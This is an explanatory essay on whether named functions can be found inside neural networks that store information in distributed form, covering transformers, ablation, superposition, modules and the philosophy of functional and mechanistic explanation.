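# Whether named functions can be recovered from neural networks that store information in distributed form

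## Two ways of describing a system that computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of these numbers. A developer can print them all and still not know which part of the network handles grammar and which handles arithmetic.

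Psychologists and engineers usually explain a complicated system by dividing it into parts, naming each part after its job, and drawing arrows to show what passes from one part to the next. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks in a similar way, by their internal parts and the roles those parts play. An old objection is that a network seems to store each thing it has learned across many numbers, and each number seems to be used for many things, so there may be no separate parts to name.

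### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit, a very simplified nerve cell. While the network is running, each unit holds one number, its activation. Units come in layers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the simplest arrangement, the activations of the input layer encode whatever the network has to work on (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say), those of the output layer give the answer, and one or more hidden layers lie between. Every connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. To find the activation $a_j$ of a unit, the computer multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function $f$, for instance one that turns negative sums into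 zero:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Because all the units do much the same arithmetic, two networks of the same shape can have different abilities only if their weights differ. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations change with every input.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The computer gives the network an input for which it has the correct output, compares the network's output with the correct one, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would bring the two closer. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that helps and goes on to the next example. This procedure is called gradient descent, and even small networks may need hundreds of thousands of rounds of it. No programmer decides which weights will store which information.

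Nearly all current language models are transformers, a more elaborate design. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's, for example from a name to a later pronoun. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") is a small network of the plain sort just described, and it works on each token's stream separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write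 one round of this as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after round $\ell$, and where they leave out a rescaling step for simplicity. Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals its starting value plus everything the heads and MLP layers have written so far, which lets a researcher ask what one particular head contributed. At the end the model converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

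### Boxes and arrows

Reading aloud is a standard example of the other kind of description. In *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, Coltheart (2006) presents a diagram in which print goes first to a box that identifies letters. Two routes lead from there to speech. One uses stored knowledge of whole words, with separate boxes for spellings, meanings and pronunciations. The other applies rules that turn letters or groups of letters into sounds.

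Readers can pronounce regular words such as "cave" correctly using either the rules or the word stores. "Have" and "yacht" break the rules, so readers need the word stores to pronounce them. An invented word such as "biddle" isn't in anyone's word stores, so readers can pronounce it only by using the rules.

A diagram like this makes predictions about damage. If the boxes are real, a person could lose one of them and keep the rest, and Coltheart matches each possible loss to a known disorder:

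| Box out of order | What goes wrong | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Store of spellings | "Have" comes out rhyming with "cave" | Regular words, invented words, spoken language |
| Store of pronunciations | The person struggles to find the sound of a word | Recognising printed words and knowing their meaning |
| Store of meanings | The person no longer knows what words mean | Telling real words from invented ones, saying words |
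| Letter-sound rules | Invented words | Familiar words, regular or not |

The first three patterns occur after brain damage or in dementia. His evidence for the last pattern comes from children who learned to read words normally for their age but remained poor at reading invented ones. Coltheart doubts that anyone could explain the selective losses among words without three separate stores. The diagram is also precise enough that Coltheart, Rastle and colleagues (2001), in *DRC*, turned it into a working computer program. Many of the properties of words that slow human readers also slowed the program.

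Engineers usually explain a transformer with a diagram that has a box for attention and a box for the MLP. These boxes stand for kinds of arithmetic that the engineers chose before training, so a label such as "MLP layer 12" tells us little about what the model has learned. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish this programmed architecture from the structure that emerges in training, and they want to explain the emergent structure.

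### Where one word is kept

The difference between the two descriptions is clearest when we ask where a single piece of knowledge, such as the pronunciation of "yacht", is located and what would happen if we removed that part.

In the dual-route program, each word has its own unit in the store of spellings. Deleting the unit for "yacht" would force the program to use its rules, which make the word rhyme with "matched". It would read "have" and every other irregular word as before.

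A network can also learn the same task from examples. Coltheart describes one from 1996 that was trained on 2,998 words and got all of them right after seeing each word with its pronunciation 300 times. No unit in the network stands for a particular word. Each printed word activates many units, and each of those units is also involved in many other words. The weights that carry activity from letters to sounds therefore jointly store how to say all the words. When a network of this type loses some units, its answers typically become somewhat less accurate across the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this graceful degradation and lists it among the attractions of such models. A reading network that lost a few units might get slightly worse at a great many words without losing any single word entirely.

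Forgetting is more direct evidence that the words share weights. If a researcher trains such a network on one set of words until it reads them all perfectly, then trains it only on a second set, its performance on the first set collapses because the new training has changed weights that the old words depended on. A system with a separate entry for each word could add entries without disturbing the existing ones.

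Coltheart takes this as evidence against networks as theories of human reading, because children do not forget old words when they learn new ones and do not need hundreds of exposures to each one. This objection is about how people read, so one can still ask how a network reads, even if it reads nothing like a child.

In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a neural network called NETtalk to pronounce English text. Analysis of its hidden units showed that it had learned to distinguish vowels from consonants. Vowels produced one characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units, and consonants produced another. So a category with an ordinary name corresponded to something inside the network, although no single unit represented it.

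### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or for another practical purpose, such as controlling it better. The paper divides the work into three steps, which it says apply equally to an engine or a piece of software. The researcher breaks the network into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests the hypotheses. If the tests fail, either the description was wrong or the network was divided in the wrong places, and the researcher tries again. Sawant and Krejčí's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) still gives this cycle as the usual procedure.

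Units that track brackets or quotation marks are an easy example of how these steps fit together. Researchers found such units by examining older language networks by hand, as Barez and colleagues recount. Decomposition is trivial here because the part is a single unit. To describe it, one collects the passages on which its activation is highest and looks for what they have in common. If they all contain an opening bracket with no closing bracket yet, "detects an unclosed bracket" is a reasonable first guess. If the guess is right, the activation should rise on new passages with an open bracket and fall when the bracket closes, and removing the unit should make the network start leaving brackets open while causing few other mistakes.

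A short statement like this, which says what a part does for the whole, is a functional label, like "store of spellings" in the reading diagram. Most parts of most networks are harder to label. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the choice of parts a core open problem because units, weights and attention heads often don't match meaningful roles. Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept the network might use and searching for what corresponds to it inside the network. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as a separate approach, though it also needs something in the network to correspond to the concept.

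### Ablation

The most common way to test what part of a network does is ablation, in which a researcher removes the part or switches it off, runs the network again, and compares the results. The reasoning is the same as with Coltheart's patients, but the researcher can choose the damage, repeat it thousands of times, and undo it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) takes the parallel literally by damaging the weights of language models and studying the text they then produce.

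"Taking away" a part means replacing its number with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary for activations, since nothing makes it a neutral state. If a head's output is normally close to some large value, setting it to zero gives the later layers a signal that never occurred in training, and any errors may come from that unfamiliar signal as much as from the missing information. Researchers therefore also use the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs, its activation on another input, or the constant that harms the network's performance least. For weights, the choice can matter less. In the aphasia experiments, replacing the damaged weights with the average of their whole matrix gave nearly the same results as replacing them with zero, because that average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

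*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The method picked out five attention heads as the most important for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Setting their output to zero lowered performance by about 41% on GSM8K and 60% on plain arithmetic, but by only 1% on general tasks. Replacing their output with average activations instead lowered it by 36%, 55% and 1%. Disabling five heads chosen at random lowered performance by about 6% on GSM8K, with a spread nearly as large as the drop, and by less than 3% on every other task.

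This looks much like the selective losses in the reading clinic, and it is evidence that the model's weights do not all contribute equally to every task. But an ablation shows only that the network needs a part for a task, not what the part contributes. The five heads might carry out a step of the calculation, copy digits from the question to where the model needs them, or keep track of which quantity the question is about. Removing them would produce the drop in any of these cases. A small effect also does not prove that a part does nothing, since another part may be able to do the same job.

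### The argument against labels

All of this work presupposes that a trained network has parts to which labels can apply. Around 1990 philosophers argued, with beliefs as their main example, that a network with distributed storage has none. A recent relative of the argument appears in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which holds that since single units respond to several unrelated things, no unit has a clean role, and that attempts to assign a concept to a specific part of the network "will typically fail". In plain words, and applied to functions in general, the argument runs:

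1. Each weight in a trained network serves many functions, and each function depends on many weights.
2. So no part of the network is set apart for one function.
3. A functional label needs a part that is set apart for the function it names.
4. So nobody can give a trained network functional labels.

If this argument is right, the second step of the interpretability cycle has nothing to describe, and better instruments will not help. But the facts about weights may be less extreme than the argument assumes, as the five maths heads hint. Even if every weight serves many functions, that shows only that no single weight is dedicated to one function. The argument needs the much stronger claim that nothing in the network is dedicated to one. The vowel pattern in NETtalk, for example, was neither a weight nor a unit. Requiring a dedicated part may also be too strict. Coltheart inferred his three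 word stores from the abilities that people lose and keep, without first finding a separate patch of brain for each.

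## What it means for information to be distributed

The argument against functional labels starts from two premises: each weight serves many functions, and each function depends on many weights. Either can be true without the other. People also use "distributed" for patterns that change with context, and for brain tissue that can take over the work of other tissue. Not all of these properties would make functional labels hard to get.

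### Spread out and shared

The usual definition comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. In a local scheme, each thing has its own unit.

Smolensky (1990) points out in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that NETtalk, the pronunciation network, uses both local and distributed representations. Its input, a string of seven letters, is local because each position has a separate unit for every letter. Its output is distributed across units that stand for properties of sounds, such as "nasal" or "front". The vowel in "we" activates several of these units, and each of them is also active for many other sounds.

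Information can be spread over many units without those units sharing it with anything else. For example, a hundred units that respond only to open brackets would spread one item over many units, but the group would be easy to label. The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that spreading was too weak to define distribution. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives the example of mental images. Psychologists who believe in them think they extend over whole areas of the cortex, yet few would call them distributed in the sense that matters for neural networks. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder argued that the essential feature is sharing, where the same space represents several contents. He called this "superposition", a word that interpretability researchers now reserve for a narrower case, explained below.

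Each weight in a network might help store three facts or three thousand, but a network can store only so many facts this way. For example, a Hopfield network, an early model of memory, can hold fewer than a fifth as many memories as it has units.

Different pieces of information can share a network's activations or its weights. If two words are represented by different patterns of activity over the same units, only one pattern can be present at a time, but the weights must allow the network to produce either. Hinton and colleagues observed that an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, which can only re-create it. Because each weight helps to store many patterns, they wrote, "it is impossible to point to a particular place" where one memory is stored.

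They showed this with a small network that learned to match 20 three-letter words to meanings chosen at random. The network had 20 middle units between the units for letters and the units for elements of meaning, and each middle unit took part in many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests. Removing a unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, and no word disappeared completely. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word.

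Another test gave stronger evidence that the words shared weights. The researchers added noise to the weights of all the middle units' connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Accuracy on the omitted words also rose substantially. The meanings were random, so the network could not have worked out the omitted words from the retrained ones. Accuracy on them rose because retraining had removed noise from weights that all the words used.

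According to the same paper, a large system would probably still contain separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the proposed network uses one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. Each group can hold a pattern for any animal or food. The group for whoever does the liking could therefore be labeled, even though no part of the network is reserved for chimpanzees.

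### Interchangeable tissue

Some of the intuition that distributed systems have no parts comes from much older work on brains. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats on mazes, removed pieces of their cortex and tested them again. On difficult mazes, the amount of cortex he removed mattered more than its location. He called this effect of quantity "mass action". He also introduced the term "equipotentiality", which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* explains as the apparent ability of any intact part to take over memory functions lost by other parts. But *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) reports that when Lashley summed up 33 years of research in 1950, he placed memories within functional areas of the cortex, not uniformly across the whole brain.

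Interchangeable parts differ from shared parts. Two disks with copies of the same files are interchangeable, although each file has its own place on each disk. A thousand memories can share a set of weights even if no weight could replace another. Results like Lashley's aren't enough to distinguish these cases. A rat might get steadily worse at running a maze as it loses cortex because its memory has many copies, because its memories share tissue, or because running the maze takes sight, touch and a sense of direction, each with its own area.

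### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Another worry is that a representation may change from one use to the next. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) discusses the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion that we can find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. If the units stand for simple properties, the remainder will include a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell, curved sides and contact with porcelain. If we start with a can of coffee instead, the remainder will not include porcelain, and if we start with a man with coffee, it will be different again.

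So there might be no single pattern for coffee, only a family of similar ones, and some properties (brown liquid touching porcelain) belong to the combination of coffee and cup rather than to either one. Smolensky thought that these patterns function much as a fixed symbol would, because similar patterns have similar effects on the rest of the network. A label such as "coffee" would then be approximately right. The example is imaginary, but the problem it illustrates doesn't depend on concepts sharing units, since the coffee patterns would vary in this way even if no other concept used their units.

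### Two memories in four weights

Even when every weight in a network serves every memory, it can sometimes be possible to remove one memory and leave the rest. A network with four weights is enough to show this. Sharing weights looks like the most serious threat to labels because it seems to rule out such removal.

The network has two input units and two output units, and each output is simply a weighted sum of the inputs. It has to store two memories. Each consists of a key (the input) and a value (the output that the key should produce):

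$$k_1=(1,1)\to v_1=(3,1), \qquad k_2=(1,-1)\to v_2=(1,3)$$

These weights do it, with each row holding the weights into one output unit:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

For $k_1$ the outputs are $2+1=3$ and $2-1=1$. For $k_2$ they are $2-1=1$ and $2+1=3$.

If the top-left weight is set to zero, $k_1$ produces (1, 1) instead of (3, 1), and $k_2$ produces (−1, 3) instead of (1, 3), so both memories are wrong. Deleting any of the other three weights also corrupts both, so no weight belongs to only one memory. An experimenter who only deleted single weights might conclude that the memories could not be separated.

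But $W$ is also the sum of two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{M_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\1.5&-1.5\end{pmatrix}}_{M_2}$$

We build $M_1$ by multiplying each number in $v_1$ by each number in $k_1$ and halving the results to compensate for the key's squared length, $1^2+1^2=2$. We build $M_2$ from $v_2$ and $k_2$ in the same way. $M_1$ turns $k_1$ into (3, 1) and $k_2$ into (0, 0), while $M_2$ turns $k_1$ into (0, 0) and $k_2$ into (1, 3). If we subtract $M_1$ from the weights, the network loses memory 1 completely but still gets memory 2 exactly right.

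This works because the keys are orthogonal, or at right angles, so multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives $1\times1+1\times(-1)=0$. Orthogonality makes the sum easy to take apart, but a weaker condition is enough. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes storing whole structures as sums of such products, and the items remain separable as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

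There is a catch. $W$ also splits into its columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here each part handles one input unit. This split is as exact as the split into memories, and there are infinitely many other exact splits. The four weights alone give no reason to prefer any of them. The reason to prefer $M_1$ and $M_2$ comes from the inputs the network receives. If these are $k_1$ and $k_2$, only one memory part is active on each input, while both columns are always active. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each would activate only one column but both memory parts. The label "memory 1" for $M_1$ therefore depends partly on the network's inputs, which is also why methods that split real weight matrices use data as well as weights.

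The example also shows when sharing becomes harmful. Two input units allow only two independent keys, so the outputs for the first two keys determine the output for any third. The key (1, 0), for instance, is half of $k_1+k_2$, so its output has to be half of $v_1+v_2$, which is (2, 2). Storing any other output for it would spoil at least one of the old memories.

The network also responds to keys that resemble an old key, without being trained on them. The input (1, 0.8), which is close to $k_1$, produces (2.8, 1.2), which is close to $v_1$. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this effect is a nuisance when the task is to remember unrelated facts, and it is then called interference. It is called generalisation when similar things should have similar consequences. For example, training a network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas like them,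 if the two animals have similar patterns.

### Composition and superposition

Whether similar things do have similar patterns depends on how the network encodes them. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, argues that the term covers two strategies, composition and superposition, which compete with each other. He uses examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989, in which a few on-off units must represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes there are sixteen combinations:

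| Code | Units needed | A red square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The unit for red squares |
| Compositional | 8 | The unit for red and the unit for squares |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on-off-off-on |

According to Olah, the compositional code and the dense code save units in unrelated ways, so the table is not a scale from less to more distributed. The compositional code describes each object by properties it shares with other objects. The dense code relies entirely on superposition, giving every combination its own pattern and packing the patterns into the same units.

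The two codes lead the network to generalise differently. Suppose it learns that red squares are dangerous. In the compositional code, training strengthens the connections from "red" and from "square", so the network will also treat a red circle as somewhat dangerous. If blue squares then turn out to be safe, training weakens the connection from "square", leaving a rule about red things that also applies to red triangles, which the network was not trained on. In the dense code, a red circle might have the pattern off-on-on-off, which shares no active units with the red square, while a blue triangle might have on-off-on-on, which shares two. What the network learned about red squares would then carry over to blue triangles, even though they have neither colour nor shape in common.

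Composition has a cost too. Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With a local code this is easy, since each combination has its own weight. With a compositional code it's impossible for a single unit that adds up its inputs. Call the weights from the four property units $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ (black, white, circle, triangle) and the threshold for responding $\theta$. We need

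$$b+c>\theta,\quad w+t>\theta,\quad b+t\le\theta,\quad w+c\le\theta$$

Adding the first pair of conditions gives $b+c+w+t>2\theta$, and adding the second pair gives $b+c+w+t\le2\theta$, so the conditions can't all hold. A compositional code generalises well because the next unit has to treat red the same way whatever the shape, but this also makes exceptions hard to handle.

The two strategies trade off against each other because they use the same limited set of patterns. A network with $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ properties can occur in any combination, the network needs $2^n$ patterns to tell the combinations apart, so it can represent at most $m$ such properties. If items never occur together, it can represent $2^m$ of them. Four units, for example, can represent four properties that combine freely or sixteen items that never occur together.

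Most real properties can combine, but only a few are present at a time. Suppose there are 100 properties and at most two occur together. There are then 5,051 possible situations (none, one or two properties), and 13 on-off units have enough patterns to represent them all. Thorpe devised a mixed code along these lines, in which units A and B together mean "green" and units D and E together mean "square". Unit A also helps represent other colours, so it can't be clearly labelled on its own, though the pair A and B can.

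### More features than dimensions

Activations can take any value, not just on and off, so it's more natural to describe a combination of units as a direction. In a layer with two units, every state is a point on a plane, called the layer's activation space, and the combination "equal amounts of A and B" is a diagonal line. A feature is a property that the network represents, often as one of these directions. In interpretability research, superposition means that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

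The smallest case is three features on a plane. Give them three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. To read how strongly a feature is present, multiply the state of the layer by the feature's direction, number by number, and add. A feature that is fully present contributes 1 to its own reading and −½ to each of the others, and those unwanted contributions are the interference. Now let the reading units turn negative sums into zero, as many units do anyway:

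| Features present | Raw readings | Readings after negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are correct. When two are present, the readings are half as strong as they should be, and when all three are present, they cancel and the result is the same as when none is present. How much these errors matter depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present half the time, half of all inputs give wrong readings. If each is present once in a hundred inputs, about three inputs in ten thousand contain two features and one in a million contains all three, so the network gains a third feature with very few wrong readings.

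Large networks have room for many more directions. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ directions that are all exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If two directions have coordinates that are all the same size, with each sign chosen by a coin toss, they are usually close to a right angle because most of the agreements and disagreements between their signs cancel. On a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction, the chance that their overlap is more than $\varepsilon$ from 0 is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 10,000 dimensions and a permitted overlap of 0.1, that chance is so small that about 70 billion directions can fit.

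The overlaps still add up. If 100 other features are active in random directions in that space, the error in reading one feature is typically about a tenth of the feature's size. If 10,000 are active, the error is as large as the feature. Hinton and colleagues found the same limit in 1986 for units that each respond to a broad range of positions. Such units can locate an object very accurately, but only if few objects are present at once.

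A network can learn to store more features than it has activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two activations and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

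Many units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a unit in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that the model has more features than units, so some units must take part in several.

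However, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic units, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about their cause. Units can also be polysemantic because the patterns they store lie at an angle to them. In the matrix example, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are two patterns over two units. Both units respond to both patterns, yet the patterns are at right angles and do not interfere. Someone who looked at the units one by one would find them just as confusing as in a case of superposition, although a rotation would separate the patterns perfectly. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can do this, and researchers need methods that search for a larger set of directions.

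The toy models showed that training can produce superposition, but not how much large language models depend on it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the units of MLP layers describe a language model as sparsely as the directions found by sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for undoing superposition. Individual units may therefore be more useful than people expected from the toy models.

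The features in the toy models were also independent of one another, and each was a single number. Many features in real networks depend on one another and take more than one number to represent. In *the world inside neural networks* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire collects cases in which related features form curved shapes. The days of the week and the months of the year lie on loops, and the years of history lie along a smooth curve. Monday's direction overlaps with Tuesday's because the days are neighbours, and the network may well use that overlap to calculate with dates. If we treated the overlap as interference and split the loop into seven separate features, we would have a label for each day but lose the order of the week.

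## What counts as a module and as a functional label

The argument against labels is that no part of a trained network is set apart for one function. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a part and as a function. People often call a part with its own function a module, but that word has at least four meanings, and a network can be modular in one sense but not another.

### Modules

The loosest meaning of "module" comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* explains that Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions inside each subsystem affect its components more than the interactions between subsystems do. A block of flats is nearly decomposable with respect to heat, because warm air spreads through one flat in minutes but heat takes hours to pass through the walls to the neighbours. We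 can therefore work out the temperatures in each flat more or less separately, but we can't infer from this what any flat is for.

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a much more specific account of mental modules. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate. A Network Perspective* lists nine features of these modules. Among other things, a module works fast and automatically, deals with a restricted subject matter, has a fixed place in the brain, and makes little use of information from the rest of the mind. The usual example of this last feature is a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but reasoning wasn't.

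Many later psychologists kept only specialisation from the list, so that a module is whatever carries out a particular function, even if its parts lie far apart in the brain. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word "module" altogether because of the resulting confusion.

Network scientists use "module" to mean a cluster they can calculate from a wiring diagram. They draw the system as a graph, with a dot for each element and a line for each connection, and look for groups of dots with many lines inside each group and few between groups. This method doesn't require guessing beforehand what the parts are for, but the clusters it finds may not correspond to functions.

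Take a control panel with four switches, one pair on the left and one pair on the right. A light should come on if the two switches in either pair disagree, and a dial should show how many of the four switches are on. A small network can do both. On each side, a unit called *either* has the value 1 if at least one switch is on, and a unit called *both* has the value 1 if both are on. Otherwise they are 0. Two more units on each side combine these values:

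$$\textit{differ}=\textit{either}-\textit{both},\qquad \textit{number}=\textit{either}+\textit{both}$$

With one switch on, *differ* and *number* are both 1. With two on, *differ* is 0 and *number* is 2. The light comes on if the sum of the two *differ* units is above zero, and the dial adds up the two *number* units.

This network has 14 units, including the switches, the light and the dial, and 20 connections. Suppose we divide it into a left group and a right group, with the light in one and the dial in the other. Then 18 of the 20 connections run within a group, so these are good clusters. But each cluster both compares switches and counts them. We could accurately label the left cluster "handles the left pair", but that label leaves out what the cluster does with the pair.

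The comparing function, however, is not a cluster. Only the two *differ* units and the light are used solely for comparison, and they have two connections among themselves and four to the rest of the network. Yet if we remove the two *differ* units, the light never comes on and the dial still works perfectly.

The term "module" is most useful if reserved for a part that both does one job and interacts with the rest much less than its own elements interact with one another. The *differ* units and the light aren't a module in this sense, but we can still give them a functional label. So a network without modules could still have parts that we can label.

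### Finding a function and finding its place

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of functions that suits networks well because it doesn't require a designer. As Craver summarises it in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, an item's function is a capacity of that item that appears in an analysis of what a larger system can do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. When we explain circulation, pumping is the heart's function, because the pumping is part of the explanation and the noise isn't. If we were explaining how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a faulty valve, the noise would matter. Likewise, a unit in a network has a function only relative to some ability of the network that we want to explain.

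Cummins called this kind of explanation functional analysis. It breaks a complicated capacity into simpler ones and states how they are organised, rather like a program. Weiskopf (2020), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, gives the example of a child's ability to divide, which we might analyse into copying numbers, multiplying, adding and so on. The child does all of these things, and the analysis doesn't mention any part of the child. Cummins required separate evidence for each simpler capacity, so we would have to check that the child can multiply when not dividing.

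Mechanistic explanation goes further and looks for the parts. A 1993 book by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describes how biologists do this, and Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) gives a short version. Decomposition means working out which tasks a system must perform to do what it does, and localisation means finding the components that perform them.

Researchers often begin by assigning a whole ability to a single component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he placed articulate speech in one area of the frontal cortex. Ylikoski points out that even if such a claim is correct, it identifies where something happens but not how, so researchers still have to explain how the smaller system produces the ability. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas, which is more informative. Ylikoski thinks failures are informative too,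 since they indicate that a researcher has divided the task wrongly or not far enough.

Researchers then often discover that the components also send signals back to one another. Bechtel's example is a 1991 model of vision in macaque monkeys, with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. The regions still seem to have different tasks, such as processing colour, shape or movement. Dense wiring is therefore weak evidence that a system has no division of labour. Bechtel requires only that we can say what a component does, even if other components influence how it does it.

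According to Ylikoski, a localised function doesn't need a single continuous region, and the region can serve more than one purpose, since several processes can rely on the same subtask. A calculator's adding circuit helps with both tax returns and shopping lists, and "adds two numbers" is the right label in both cases. This is a problem for the argument against labels, that no part has one function because each weight serves many functions. A part can contribute to many of the things a network does by doing the same thing every time. But localisation does require that we can study the component separately and understand how it works, and distributed storage might prevent that.

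In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza applies decomposition and localisation to artificial networks. His main example from vision is a 2021 study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers sorted the units of its early layers into families, traced the weights between the families, and gave an account in which units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to lines, which in turn feed units that respond to curves. InceptionV1's designers hadn't planned any of these families.

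### Whether an explanation has to name parts

Coltheart's reading diagram doesn't show where in the brain its boxes are, and philosophers disagree about whether a diagram like this is complete. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once somebody fills in that structure.

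One argument for this view concerns evidence. If two diagrams both predict the right behaviour, but neither is meant to describe real components, it's hard to see what would make one right and the other merely possible. Weiskopf replies that we can confirm a functional analysis in the same way as any other hypothesis. Suppose our analysis is that a child divides by using multiplication. If the child gets division problems right but can't multiply, the analysis is wrong, and we can find this out without looking at the child's brain.

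Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, takes a useful example from the critics of Piccinini and Craver. In a 1969 memory experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then a test number, and asked whether the test number had been on the list. They took equally long to answer "yes" and "no". If people stopped searching as soon as they found a match, "yes" answers should have been faster, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This explains the response times without naming any part of the brain.

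Rumana concedes that functional analysis can stand alone when we want to explain a general type of behaviour, which different mechanisms might produce. She sides with Piccinini and Craver about single episodes, where everything that made a difference belongs in the explanation, including the objects involved. Even there, she grants their critics that if the nature of a task doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, functional analysis includes something that a description of the mechanism lacks.

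Weiskopf seems right that an explanation need not name parts, and some researchers want to explain neural networks without naming them. But a functional label is by definition a statement about a part. An experiment like Sternberg's could show that a language model checks every item on a list without showing which heads or weights do the checking. There's also less reason to study only behaviour in a network than in a child. Many different procedures can produce the same behaviour, and researchers can easily record and change anything inside a network to find out which one it uses.

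### Labels for content and labels for roles

Labels come in two easily confused kinds. A content label, such as "represents Paris", specifies what an internal state stands for, while a role label, such as "copies the previous token", specifies what a part does with whatever it receives. An attention head with this role would move information about "Paris" when the previous token is "Paris" and about "the" when it is "the".

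Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle, and they call what it stands for the content.

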